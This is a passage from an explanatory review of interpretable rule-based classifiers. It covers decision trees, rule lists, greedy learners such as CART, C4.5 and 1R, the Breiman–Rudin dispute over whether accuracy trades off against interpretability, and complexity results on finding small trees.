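# Learning Interpretable Rule-Based Classifiers from Labelled Data: Methods and Evidence

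## Rule-based classifiers, labelled data and the claim to be tested

A classifier sorts examples into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or patients into those likely to have a stroke and those not. In machine learning, an algorithm builds the classifier from labelled data, which are past examples marked with the correct answer. Many widely used classifiers are large neural networks or ensembles (hundreds of models with combined predictions), and nobody can follow their workings by hand. Rule-based classifiers are an older and simpler alternative. They consist of if-then statements or branching yes/no tests, so a person can work out the prediction for any example from a printed copy.

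Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it (quoted in Bau, 2024, *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*). From the 1980s on, one response was to use only models that people can read, such as decision trees. Researchers still dispute whether this restriction reduces accuracy, and by how much. AI safety researchers care about the answer because people could inspect a readable system for dangerous behaviour before relying on it. Several proposals to build large AI systems in readable form are based on this hope.

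### One classifier in three forms

Suppose a café owner keeps a diary of whether the outdoor tables filled up.

| Day | Rain | Above 18 °C | Weekend | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | yes | yes | no | not full |
| Tuesday | no | yes | no | full |
| Wednesday | no | no | no | not full |
| Friday | no | yes | no | full |
| Saturday | no | no | yes | full |
| Sunday | yes | no | yes | not full |

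Each row is an example. Rain, temperature and weekend are its features, the measured properties that a rule can test. The data is tabular because every column already has a meaning. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) state the general problem in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*. The data consists of *n* pairs of an instance *x* and a label *y*, linked by some unknown process *f\**, so that *y* = *f\**(*x*). A learning algorithm takes the pairs and returns a function *f* that approximates *f\**. For the classifier to be readable, *f* has to come from a set of functions that people can understand.

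From the diary an algorithm might learn a classifier that one can write in three ways.

- As a decision tree: test for rain. If it rains, predict "not full". If it is dry, test the temperature. Above 18 °C, predict "full"; otherwise test the day, and predict "full" at the weekend and "not full" on a weekday.
- As a rule list: if it rains, predict "not full"; else if it is above 18 °C, predict "full"; else if it is the weekend, predict "full"; else predict "not full".
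- As a rule set: predict "full" if it is dry and above 18 °C, or if it is dry and the weekend. Otherwise predict "not full".

The tree, rule list and rule set give the same answer for every possible day, but they read differently. In the tree, every day follows exactly one path to one of four end points, called leaves. In the rule list, a rule's meaning depends on its position. "If it is above 18 °C, predict full" is false for a warm wet Monday, and holds only because the rain rule comes before it. Each rule in the rule set is true by itself, so a reader can use it alone, but the rules have to repeat the condition "dry". Two of them can also apply at once, as on a warm dry Saturday. That does no harm here, but a rule set needs a tie-break when rules that apply together predict different classes. A model's sparsity, or how small it is, therefore depends on what one counts. This classifier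 has four leaves as a tree, three rules and a default as a rule list, and two rules with four conditions as a rule set.

### Measuring whether a classifier works

Accuracy on the diary is weak evidence that a tree will predict well, because a tree with a separate leaf for every date would match all past days and be useless for tomorrow. This fault, called overfitting, occurs when a model fits accidents of the particular examples, such as roadworks on a warm Tuesday, along with the pattern that will recur. The usual safeguard is to train the algorithm on some of the examples (the training data) and count its mistakes on others that played no part in the learning (the test data). The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, describes a 1970s project to predict whether a compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum, a chart of the weights of its fragments. Of 30,000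 compounds of known structure, he used 25,000 for training and 5,000 for the test. With fewer examples, researchers use cross-validation. They might leave out a tenth of the examples, train on the rest, test on that tenth, and average the results over many such rounds.

Test sets have limits too. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at the firm Fair, Isaac, wrote in a comment printed with Breiman's paper that analysts sometimes adjust their models while looking at the test sample, which biases the result. He added that the test sample usually comes from the current population, although the model will be used on a future one.

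When there are few examples, many models can also fit them equally well. Guidotti and colleagues give an invented table of five patients and their Covid-19 test results. Three different rules each get all five right: "positive if exhaled carbon monoxide is above 4 parts per million", "positive if lung capacity is below 4 litres" and "positive if diffusion capacity is below 90 per cent". Breiman named this multiplicity the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set of a dataset contains all models of a given kind that perform within a small margin of the best.

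Accuracy is the share of test examples that a classifier gets right, and it means little without a baseline. Of 155 hepatitis patients in one of Breiman's datasets, 32 died, so predicting that every patient survives gives an error of 20.6 per cent. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability, had an error of 17.4 per cent, only 3.2 percentage points below that baseline.

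The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is harder to inflate in this way. It applies to models that output a score, and a tree can use the share of positive training examples in each leaf as its score. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. A model that predicts survival for every patient gives them all the same score, so its AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

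### White-box models and explanations after the fact

A white-box model is one whose computation a person can read and follow. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black-box model that someone produces after training. Breiman describes a computer scientist who managed portfolios using stock predictions from large neural networks. When asked how he explained them to clients, he said his group fitted trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showed clients the trees, adding, "Keeps them happy!" The trees were readable, but they were post-hoc explanations of predictions made by the networks.

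The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues against this practice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has no reason to trust any of the explanations. Even an explanation that matches the predictions can misdescribe how the black box reaches them. For example, a black box might predict re-arrest from age and criminal record without using race. Because age and record correlate with race in the data Rudin has worked with, an explanation model could match most of the predictions with a rule about race, which the black box does not use. This mismatch cannot arise with a white-box model, although some researchers doubt that people who can follow a rule by hand also understand it.

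### Three meanings of "from labels alone"

The claim that an algorithm learned a readable model from labels alone can mean that no human wrote the rules, that no human designed the features, or that no black-box model served as teacher. A result may meet one of these conditions and fail another.

Ambulance crews memorise a decision tree called START to sort casualties in seconds. Bau gives it as an example of a tree that people run by hand. START shows that small trees can be useful, but because people designed it, it is not evidence about whether an algorithm could have found it.

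In Breiman's chlorine project, an algorithm built a decision tree from the known structures of compounds, not from another model. The tree was 95 per cent accurate both on compounds with chlorine and on compounds without. But the algorithm chose from 1,500 yes/no questions that the researchers had written after studying what chlorine looks like in a mass spectrum, so much of the chemistry was in the questions before learning began.

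The café owner decided to record rain, and somebody chose 18 °C as the temperature cut-off. Turning a number into yes/no tests is called binarisation, and an algorithm can often do it from the data. Choosing what to measure is harder to automate. For raw images, a short rule about the brightness of three pixels would be easy to read but would mean nothing to the reader. Rudin herself says that sparsity in pixels makes no sense.

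No human wrote the portfolio manager's trees, but they fail the condition that there be no teacher model, because they learned from a neural network's outputs. Someone had to train that network first, and a tree that copies a network also copies its mistakes. Some current work uses a teacher deliberately. In the framework of Guidotti and colleagues, the learning algorithm takes instances, labels and a function that may be opaque, and returns an interpretable function. This may be a sensible way to get a good tree, but it is weaker evidence that labels alone are enough. Any claim that they are needs checking against all three conditions.

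### What "competitive" has to mean

Authors often describe their readable model as "competitive" with black boxes, but the term is meaningless unless they specify which black-box model they compared it with, which dataset they used and how large the readable model is.

*XNNTab* (2025), a paper on a more readable kind of neural network for tables, compares several methods on seven datasets using macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most members of each class with few false alarms. On the dataset abbreviated CO, a single decision tree scored 0.844, about the same as one standard black box, a random forest (an ensemble of many randomised trees), which scored 0.838. The tree scored well below another standard black box, XGBoost (0.942), which trains trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it. On the dataset GE, the tree scored 0.448, below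 both the random forest (0.596) and XGBoost (0.638).

The methods that rule-based classifiers are compared against also change with time. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) compares 14 methods on 55 two-class datasets, including TabICL and TabPFN, which are neural networks trained in advance to classify rows of a new table from its labelled rows. An ensemble version of TabICL reached a mean accuracy of 83.33 per cent. The paper's own variants reached between 82.79 and 82.88 per cent. It calls them interpretable because one can see how much weight each labelled row has in a prediction. A neural network computes those weights, so nobody could work them out by hand, and the near-tie is not evidence about rules. A mean over 55 datasets can also hide large losses on a few. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which ran sixteen interpretable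 methods on 216 tabular datasets, describes systematic evaluations as scarce and often limited to aggregate figures.

A decision tree is readable only while it is small, yet the *XNNTab* results table marks decision trees as fully interpretable without listing their sizes. On a large dataset, an unrestricted tree can grow thousands of leaves. A reader could trace one example through it, but could not take in the whole tree, notice that two branches make no sense together, or see whom a changed threshold would affect. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, proposes as a practical limit that the model should fit on an index card or a sheet of paper.

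A partial exception is the rule set for refusing loans that Rudin imagines in her earlier paper, with rules such as "credit history too short and at least one bad past trade". It could contain hundreds of rules, and the bank would still need to show a refused applicant only one that applied. That would give the applicant a short, true reason, but a regulator who wanted to know whom the bank turns away would have to read all the rules.

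### Breiman's claim and Rudin's reply

Breiman helped invent CART, the 1984 algorithm that became the standard way to learn decision trees. CART is greedy, meaning that it adds whichever test looks best at each step and never reconsiders its earlier choices. Breiman once showed a meeting of Colorado judges a large tree about delays in criminal trials, and afterwards overheard one of them say he had known District N was dragging its feet. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave random forests, which he also developed, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He concluded that accuracy and simplicity are in conflict.

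His main evidence was that the forest had the lower test error on all ten datasets in his comparison. Six of them show the range of results.

| Dataset | Random forest, test error (%) | Single CART tree, test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.2 | 25.3 |
| Glass | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Breast cancer | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Satellite | 8.6 | 14.8 |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Letters | 3.4 | 12.4 |

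Breiman also argued that a readable model can mislead its readers if it predicts badly, and this argument is harder to dismiss than the table. In a logistic regression on the hepatitis data, variables 7 and 11 appeared important, yet a regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9 per cent, worse than predicting survival for everybody. The forest had an error of 12.3 per cent. When Breiman scrambled one variable at a time and measured how much the forest's error rose, variables 12 and 17 appeared important, and either one by itself gave an error of 14.3 per cent. He advised getting the most accurate model first and then finding out why it works.

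Rudin calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, but her claim is about structured data with naturally meaningful features. With such data, she writes, complex classifiers and much simpler ones often show no significant difference in performance after preprocessing. This assumes that people have already designed the features, so even if she is right, it does not follow that labels alone are enough.

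Part of Rudin's case is that Breiman tested the wrong thing. CART does not look for the best tree of a given size, and she says that such methods may use 200 conditions where 5 would be as accurate. In her 2025 reply, she argues that he confused CART with decision trees in general, and that by "simple" he meant only CART trees and linear models. She excuses him, saying that computers of the time could not search for anything better.

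She also uses the Rashomon effect to argue against him. If a dataset admits many models of nearly equal accuracy, some of them are probably simple. In the 2018 paper she only suspected that such large sets are common. In the reply she links them to noise, meaning that examples with identical features can have different outcomes, as with re-arrest or illness. She argues that extra complexity can add little accuracy on noisy problems. She concedes that complex neural networks dominate vision and language, where a picture of a chair is always a picture of a chair. Breiman's table partly fits this. The forest barely helped on diabetes but removed almost two thirds of the errors on digits. However, it also removed more than a quarter of the errors on glass, which is tabular, though that comparison is rough because the dataset has only 214 examples in six classes.

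Rudin also cites her team's attempt to predict electrical failures in New York from messy records, some more than a century old. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' results differed by at most 1 per cent, but reading the models exposed faults in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions considerably. This is her own account of the project, and people made the improvements by reworking the features, so it supports the value of readable models more than that of learning without human help. Rudin adds that journals reward large gains over rival methods, so researchers leave out strong baselines or tune them badly. Researchers who propose readable models have the same incentive.

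Hoadley had told Breiman much the same in 2001. At Fair, Isaac he built a credit score from 27 characteristics and 162 weights, and it slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that the firm's method was an exception, while Rudin says it is the norm. But Hoadley's score also beat the smaller scorecards that the firm normally used, on all four test samples, so some added size improved performance. It was also an additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each characteristic, rather than a set of rules. Rudin counts additive models as simple, so evidence for her claim is not always evidence for trees and rule lists.

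A better search for the best small tree would test the two positions. If the B grade for prediction reflects a limit of trees in general, most of the accuracy gap between the small tree and a random forest should remain. If it reflects how CART builds trees, the gap should nearly close on noisy tabular data but remain on pixel data.

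## Early experiments: greedily learned rules against rules written by experts

Rudin criticizes CART for its greedy search. CART starts with all the training examples in one group, splits them using whichever single test looks best, and then does the same with each of the two new groups. Nearly all tree and rule learners of the 1980s and 1990s were also greedy. Even so, in some early experiments, greedily learned rules did better than rules written by experts.

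### Growing a tree one split at a time

To decide which test looks best, the algorithm needs a measure of how mixed a group is. CART normally uses Gini impurity. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of the classes in a group, then

Gini = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

This is the chance of mislabelling a random member of the group by giving it a label drawn at random from the same group. It is 0 when all the examples belong to one class and 0.5 for an even mix of two classes. ID3 and its successor C4.5, both by the computer scientist Ross Quinlan, use entropy instead:

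Entropy = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

For two classes, entropy ranges from 0 to 1. With either measure, the algorithm calculates the impurity of each group that a test would create, averages these values weighted by group size, and subtracts the average from the impurity before the split. The difference is the gain, and CART and ID3 choose the test with the largest gain.

The café diary has three full days and three that were not, so its Gini impurity is 0.5. Testing for rain puts the two wet days in one group (impurity 0) and the four dry days, three of them full, in the other (0.375). The weighted average is 0.25, so the gain is 0.25. Temperature gains only 0.06 and the weekend nothing, so the tree tests for rain first. Among the four dry days, temperature has the largest gain, and the weekend test then separates the two cool ones, completing a tree that the café owner could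 have drawn by hand.

For a numeric feature, the algorithm sorts the values and tries a cut between each pair of neighbours. For a categorical feature, ID3 makes one branch for every value, so splitting on patients' names would give the maximum gain but produce a tree that can't classify new patients. C4.5 corrects for this by dividing the gain by the entropy of the split itself, which is high when a test spreads the examples over many branches.

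A tree grown until every leaf is pure will usually overfit. To limit this, the algorithm can stop splitting when a group is too small or no test yields enough gain, or it can grow the full tree and then cut it back, which is called pruning. CART adds a fixed penalty for each leaf to the tree's training error, keeps the pruned tree with the lowest total, and sets the penalty by cross-validation. C4.5 makes a deliberately pessimistic estimate of each branch's error rate on new examples, and replaces the branch with a leaf if the leaf's estimated error rate is no higher.

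### Eight rows that mislead a greedy learner

In the table below, the label is 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1. C is not part of that definition but happens to match the label in six of the eight rows.

| Row | A | B | C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
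| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Gini impurity of the whole table is 0.5. Splitting on either A or B gives two groups of four, each with two 1s and two 0s, so the impurity stays at 0.5. Splitting on C gives one group with three 1s out of four and another with one out of four, and the impurity falls to 0.375. A greedy learner therefore starts with C. On both sides it then tests B, and then A where B is 0. The resulting tree has six leaves and no training errors, although a tree that tests A first and B second needs only four leaves.

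The greedy tree is also wrong about the two combinations missing from the table. It predicts 1 instead of 0 when A, B and C are all 1, and 0 instead of 1 when only B is 1. A smaller tree would not necessarily avoid these mistakes. A four-leaf tree that tests B first, then C if B is 1 and A if B is 0, makes both of them, and because it fits all eight rows, only more data could rule it out.

Pruning cannot turn the six-leaf tree into the four-leaf tree that starts with A, because it only removes branches and the six-leaf tree starts with C. If the penalty per leaf is below one sixteenth, CART keeps all six leaves. If it is between one sixteenth and one quarter, CART prunes the tree to the test on C, which gets two rows wrong. Early stopping can do worse. Without column C, no single test has any gain, so a learner that requires a gain to split returns a single leaf that is right for half the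 rows. Mathematical guarantees for greedy trees assume that some single test is always informative, which is false without column C.

Nevill-Manning, Holmes and Witten (1995), in *The development of Holte's 1R Classifier*, thought it was a common fault of practical learning algorithms to dismiss a feature as irrelevant when it matters a great deal in combination with others.

### Learning one rule at a time

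Greedy rule learners find one good rule, set aside the examples it covers, and look for the next rule among the rest.

The AQ family of algorithms, which Ryszard Michalski began in 1969, picks one example of the class it is trying to describe and looks for conditions that cover this example and none from other classes. It keeps the best such rule, removes the examples the rule covers and repeats the process with another example. The basic version assumes that the data has no errors. CN2, from 1989, produces a rule list and accepts rules that are only mostly right. It builds each rule one condition at a time while keeping a fixed number of the best candidates, and it rejects any rule whose fit to the data is not statistically significant.

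RIPPER, from 1995, grows each rule on about two thirds of the remaining examples and immediately prunes it on the other third. It stops adding rules when another would make the combined description of the rules and their exceptions much longer. It then tries to replace each finished rule, so it is a little less greedy than the other methods.

A simple learner of this kind also learns the wrong rules from the eight rows. The best single condition for label 1 is "C is 1", which is right in three rows of four. With "B is 1" added, the rule covers rows 3 and 4 and makes no mistakes on these rows. For the remaining rows, the learner finds "A is 1 and B is 0". The resulting two rules have four conditions in total, so they are no longer than the correct rule set and much simpler than the six-leaf tree. They make the same two mistakes on the missing combinations.

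### Soybean diseases

In the 1970s, engineers built expert systems, which are programs that give advice by applying specialists' rules. They got the rules mostly by interviewing the specialists, which was slow. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, argued that experts can state less of what they know as a skill becomes more complex, although they can still teach an apprentice through examples. The alternative was to give the examples to a learning algorithm.

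Michalski and R. L. Chilausky published a direct comparison in 1980, on the diagnosis of soybean diseases in Illinois. By Michie's account, the algorithm learned from 307 diagnosed plants, each described by 35 features, while the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen worked out rules with the researchers in interviews. On 376 new cases, Jacobsen's rules were 83 per cent accurate, while the learned rules got only one plant wrong, an accuracy of more than 99 per cent. Jacobsen then improved his rules to 93 per cent, but eventually adopted the learned ones as his reference. Michie had a stake in rule learning, as his laboratory had developed its own rule-learning program, which had a commercial version.

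The Illinois group's own figures from 1983 show a smaller difference in the same direction. In *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, Michalski, Davis and colleagues tested both kinds of rules on 340 cases.

| Result on 340 cases | Expert-derived rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among those offered | 96.9% | 100% |
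| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases offered | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The expert-derived rules nearly always included the right disease but listed it first much less often. The order depended on how the system scored the rules. It gives each rule a score between 0 and 1 according to how well the plant meets its conditions, then lists the disease with the highest score and any other within 0.2 of it. In the expert-derived rules, important symptoms count for 80 per cent of the score and confirming ones for 20 per cent. In one example, a plant has all the important signs of powdery mildew and one of the two confirming signs, so the score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Downy mildew scores 0.79, mainly because the growth is on the wrong side of the leaf. The two scores are within 0.2 of each other, so the system lists both diseases.

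The researchers assumed the 80/20 weights and chose the scoring formulas and cut-offs by experiment. So the learned rules were compared with a formal version of what pathologists had said, and some of the 26-point gap may come from translating their statements into that form. Jacobsen's improvement from 83 to 93 per cent also suggests that his first set of rules did not fully capture what he knew.

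The learned rules were readable, but they did not always describe a disease the way a pathologist would expect. The rule for purple seed stain has two alternatives. One lists eight conditions, including purple seeds. The other requires only normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size, and has no condition on colour. This second alternative can work as long as no other disease on the system's list of 17 fits it, but it would be a poor definition of the disease, and a pathologist could see that by reading the rule.

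People also supplied more than the labels. For the 1983 system, the pathologists and computer scientists chose 41 features that were relevant to the diseases and that a grower could judge in the field without a microscope. They also decided which values each feature could take, and deliberately kept those values coarse. Michie conceded that, in general, he knew of no source except the specialist for what to measure. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people don't have to write the rules, though it does little to show that labels are all they need to supply.

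Later users found problems in the data. Mooney (1990) noted that the 1980 paper covers 15 diseases, while a version of the data he believed to be the original has 19, and he wondered why the last four were not reported. Marion Edwards examined a public copy in 1991 and wrote a note about it, which Bloedorn passed on to the archive that held the copy (*Soybean data explanation*, 1992). She found 144 cases with a normal stem but a fallen plant, probably because someone had swapped the codes for yes and no. She could not reproduce the published results by hand and suspected that her copy was not the original data.

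Her note also shows how errors in the data could favour the learned rules. For the disease phyllosticta leaf spot, the expert's rule required normal or higher rainfall and the learned rule required normal or lower. The public copy of the data agrees with the learned rule, while another file that Michalski sent her agrees with the expert. Edwards could not tell which was correct. A learning algorithm fits its rules to the records, so a recording error shared by the training and test cases lowers only the expert's score.

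Other methods soon did about as well. The archive's description, *Large Soybean Database* (1988), lists a result of 97.1 per cent for a method based on weighted networks, with 290 training and 340 test cases. The original experiment compared the learned rules only with the expert's, so it cannot show whether readable rules perform as well as black-box models.

### One-feature rules against C4.5

Learned rules and trees usually combine several features. *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993) examined how many are necessary by comparing C4.5 with 1R, a program whose rules use a single feature. For each feature, 1R builds a rule that assigns each value the most common class among the training examples with that value. It divides numeric features into intervals and, to limit overfitting, normally requires every interval except the last to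 contain more than six examples of one class. It then keeps the rule with the fewest training errors.

Holte took 16 datasets, trained both programs on a random two thirds of each and tested them on the remaining third. He repeated this 25 times and averaged the results, some of which are below.

| Dataset | Always predicting the commonest class (%) | 1R (%) | C4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 70.3 | 68.7 | 72.0 |
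| Hepatitis | 79.4 | 76.3 | 81.2 |
| Glass | 35.5 | 53.8 | 63.2 |
| Iris flowers | 33.3 | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| Congressional votes | 61.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| Mushrooms | 51.8 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Soybean (small version) | 36.2 | 81.0 | 97.5 |
| Chess endgames | 52.2 | 67.6 | 99.2 |

Over all 16 datasets, 1R was 5.7 percentage points less accurate on average. Most of that gap came from the chess and soybean data, and on the other 14 datasets it was 3.1 points. *In Defense of C4.5* replied that a gap of this size, though small in absolute terms, was still significant. How much it matters depends on how the classifier is used. On the mushroom data, 1R was only 1.6 points behind, but it misclassified about one mushroom in sixty as edible or poisonous.

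The near-ties also have different explanations. On the iris data, a single measurement provides almost all the information needed to predict the class. On breast cancer and hepatitis, 1R is less accurate than always predicting the most common class, and C4.5 beats that baseline by less than two points, so the small gap mostly shows that neither program learned much. Holte noted that few other systems had done better on those two datasets. But Breiman's random forest later reached 87.7 per cent on hepatitis, which shows that the data contained predictive patterns C4.5's greedy tree had missed.

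A single feature might even have been enough to find much of it. Holte also measured the best accuracy that any of 1R's candidate rules reached on the test examples. On hepatitis this was 85.1 per cent, against 76.3 for the rule that 1R chose, though the higher figure is optimistic because it uses the test answers to choose the rule. Breiman's analysis also found two variables that each predicted well alone. The main difficulty on this small dataset seems to have been choosing the right simple rule from the candidates. Averaged over the 16 datasets, the best candidate's accuracy was only 2.1 points below C4.5's.

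C4.5's trees were much larger than 1R's rules. Their longest path had 6.6 tests on average, and 13 on the chess data. But the average example needed only 2.3 tests to reach a leaf, so a person could check most individual predictions quickly, even when the whole tree was hard to understand.

Again, people had supplied the features. A chess expert had designed those in the endgame data, using a special version of ID3, to make a hard problem easy for a decision tree. Holte suspected that the soybean features had been chosen in a similar way, though he judged most of the other datasets to be typical of a common class of real problems. He also deleted the columns in two datasets that identified individual examples. One good feature can make a large difference. Removing the best one from the votes data lowered 1R's accuracy from 95.2 to 86.8 per cent and C4.5's from 95.6 to 89.4.

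Holte proposed one-feature rules as a benchmark that any more complex model should beat, and this is still a sensible check. His comparison with C4.5 is less useful now because C4.5 is no longer the standard of accuracy. On the glass data, the error rates were 46.2 per cent for 1R and 36.8 per cent for C4.5. Eight years later, Breiman's random forest had an error rate of 22.0 per cent. The two studies split the data differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the forest's error was much lower than that of either simpler model.

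### Brill's part-of-speech tagger

Eric Brill applied greedy rule learning to text. A part-of-speech tagger labels every word in a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, which is difficult because many words can be more than one of these. "Run" is a verb in "they want to run" and a noun in "a long run". By the early 1990s, statistical taggers were learning from text that people had already tagged and storing what they learned as probabilities. In *Transformation-Based Error-Driven Learning and Natural Language Processing* (1995), Brill objected that such methods are hard to understand and improve because they hold linguistic knowledge only indirectly, in large, opaque tables of statistics.

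His method, which he first published in 1992, learns a sequence of corrections:

1. Give every word in the training text a simple first tag, usually the one it has most often.
2. Compare these tags with the correct ones and find the errors.
3. Generate candidate corrections by filling in templates such as "change tag X to tag Y if the previous word has tag Z".
4. Score each candidate by the number of errors it would remove, minus the number it would introduce.
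5. Apply the best candidate to the whole text, add it to the list, and return to step 2. Stop when no candidate improves the tags enough.

Suppose the first pass tags "run" as a noun everywhere. The candidate "change noun to verb if the previous word is *to*" might correct 90 words and spoil 12, as in "a trip to town", where "town" is a noun, for a score of 78. If no other candidate scores higher, it becomes the first rule, and a later rule can fix some of the words it spoiled. To tag a new sentence, the program makes the same first guesses and then applies the corrections in the order it learned them.

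The output resembles a rule list, except that every rule is applied in order, instead of only the first one that matches. A later rule can therefore undo an earlier rule's change or create the conditions for another rule to apply. Each rule is short and makes sense to anyone who knows some grammar, but a word's final tag can depend on several rules, including ones that changed the tags of neighbouring words. The learning is greedy because the algorithm never removes a rule, although it can add new rules to correct the mistakes of earlier ones.

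Brill's tagger was about as accurate as the statistical taggers of its time, but used a list of rules instead of statistical tables. In one respect this is a better test than the soybean study, because it compares the learned rules with another learned model rather than with a person's first attempt at writing rules. The tagger also worked on raw text rather than a prepared table of measurements. But people still had to choose the set of tags, label a large body of text word by word, and write the templates that determine what a rule can refer to. If no template refers to a word five places back, the algorithm cannot learn a rule about it, however useful that rule would be.

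Neural networks have since overtaken both kinds of tagger. They learn from the text which parts of the context matter, so they don't need hand-written templates, but what they learn can't be read as a list of corrections.

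## Mathematical results on whether small accurate models exist and can be found

On the eight-row table, a greedy learner grew a tree with six leaves when four were enough. Theorists have studied how well a fast algorithm can avoid such mistakes since the 1970s, and they have answered much of that question. They know less about whether a small, accurate model exists for a given dataset.

### The cost of finding the smallest tree

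Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that constructing an optimal decision tree is NP-complete. A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm always finds one in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input size. A polynomial-time algorithm for one such problem would give one for all of them, so most computer scientists expect that none exists. Hyafil and Rivest studied trees that identify each object in a collection by yes/no tests, where the optimal tree uses the fewest tests on average. They showed that a polynomial-time algorithm for finding this tree would also solve a problem already known to be NP-complete, that of choosing triples from a list so that every item appears exactly once. Others later proved similar results for trees that only have to separate classes, and for minimizing the number of leaves.

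The theorem concerns the worst case as problems grow, so it does not rule out finding the best small tree for an ordinary dataset. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees up to four tests deep on only 20 yes/no features. An algorithm need not build them all, because once it has fixed the first test, the best subtree for the examples on one side does not depend on those on the other, and it can solve the two sides separately. Doing the same at each level leaves 20 × (2 × 19) × (2 × 18) × (2 × 17) = 930,240 choices at the lowest level, which a laptop can handle.

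With 50 features and trees ten tests deep, the same count is about 2 × 10¹⁹. Nobody could take in a tree that deep, so for readable trees the number of features is a bigger problem than the depth. Binarisation can make the number of features very large. A numeric column with 1,000 different values allows 999 cut-offs, so 20 such columns give almost 20,000 yes/no features, and even a tree four tests deep then has more than 10¹⁸ choices at the lowest level.

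Finding a tree that is nearly the smallest is also hard. Thomas Hancock, Tao Jiang, Ming Li and John Tromp showed in 1996 that, under a widely believed assumption about NP-complete problems, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tree or rule list whose size is within any constant factor of the smallest one that fits the data. In 2023 Caleb Koch, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan proved that learning a tree as small as the one that generated the labels is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem), even if the algorithm can choose any examples and get their labels.

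### Short rules in a list

Rule lists are easier to learn if each rule is short and one does not insist on the shortest list. In 1987 Rivest studied lists whose rules have at most *k* conditions each, and assumed that some list of this kind gets every label right. His algorithm has four steps:

1. Write down every combination of at most *k* conditions. With 50 yes/no features and *k* = 2 there are 5,001 of them, including the empty combination, which covers everything.
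2. Find a combination that covers at least one of the remaining examples and covers examples of one class only.
3. Add it to the end of the list as a rule that predicts this class, and remove the examples it covers.
4. Go back to step 2 until no examples remain.

The algorithm is greedy, but it always has a valid choice for step 2 while examples remain. In the unknown correct list, one rule is the first that covers at least one remaining example. No earlier rule covers any of the remaining examples, so this rule decides all the ones it covers, and they must all have the class it predicts. Its conditions are therefore a valid choice for step 2. The algorithm may pick a different combination, but the same reasoning applies to the examples that are left.

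On the eight-row table with *k* = 1, each condition on its own covers rows from both classes. The algorithm therefore stops at once, which proves that no list of one-condition rules fits the table. With *k* = 2 it can find "if B is 1 and C is 1, predict 1; else if B is 1, predict 0; else if A is 1, predict 1; else predict 0". This list fits all eight rows but makes the same two mistakes as the greedy tree on the combinations missing from the table.

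For a fixed *k*, the running time and the number of examples needed for a given accuracy on new data are both polynomial in the number of features, which is why theorists call such lists learnable. The result also covers trees at most *k* tests deep, since each leaf of such a tree is a rule with at most *k* conditions.

Rivest's theorem does not limit the length of the list, which may run to hundreds of rules. It also requires perfect labels. If two patients have identical records but different outcomes, no combination of conditions can separate them and the algorithm gets stuck. Vitaly Feldman, Venkatesan Guruswami, Prasad Raghavendra and Yi Wu showed in 2009 that errors make the problem much harder. Even when a single "and" rule of any length is right on 99 per cent of the examples, finding a list of one-condition rules that is right on just 51 per cent is NP-hard in general. Their proof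 needs rules with many conditions, however. If the good rule has at most three conditions and there are 50 features, a computer can try all 161,801 combinations.

### A guarantee for greedy trees

In the 1990s, Michael Kearns and Yishay Mansour gave a mathematical reason why greedy trees often work. They assumed that, however one reweights the examples, some single test predicts the label with an error of at most 1/2 − γ, where γ is a fixed advantage over guessing. Each round of splitting then reduces the impurity by a guaranteed proportion, and the tree eventually reaches any error rate above zero. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) uses this result in a theorem about trees that pass difficult cases to a black box.

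The guaranteed tree can be far too large to read. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, adapted the proof to bound the depth, and for single tests the bound is

depth ≤ ln(1/(2ε)) / (2γ²)

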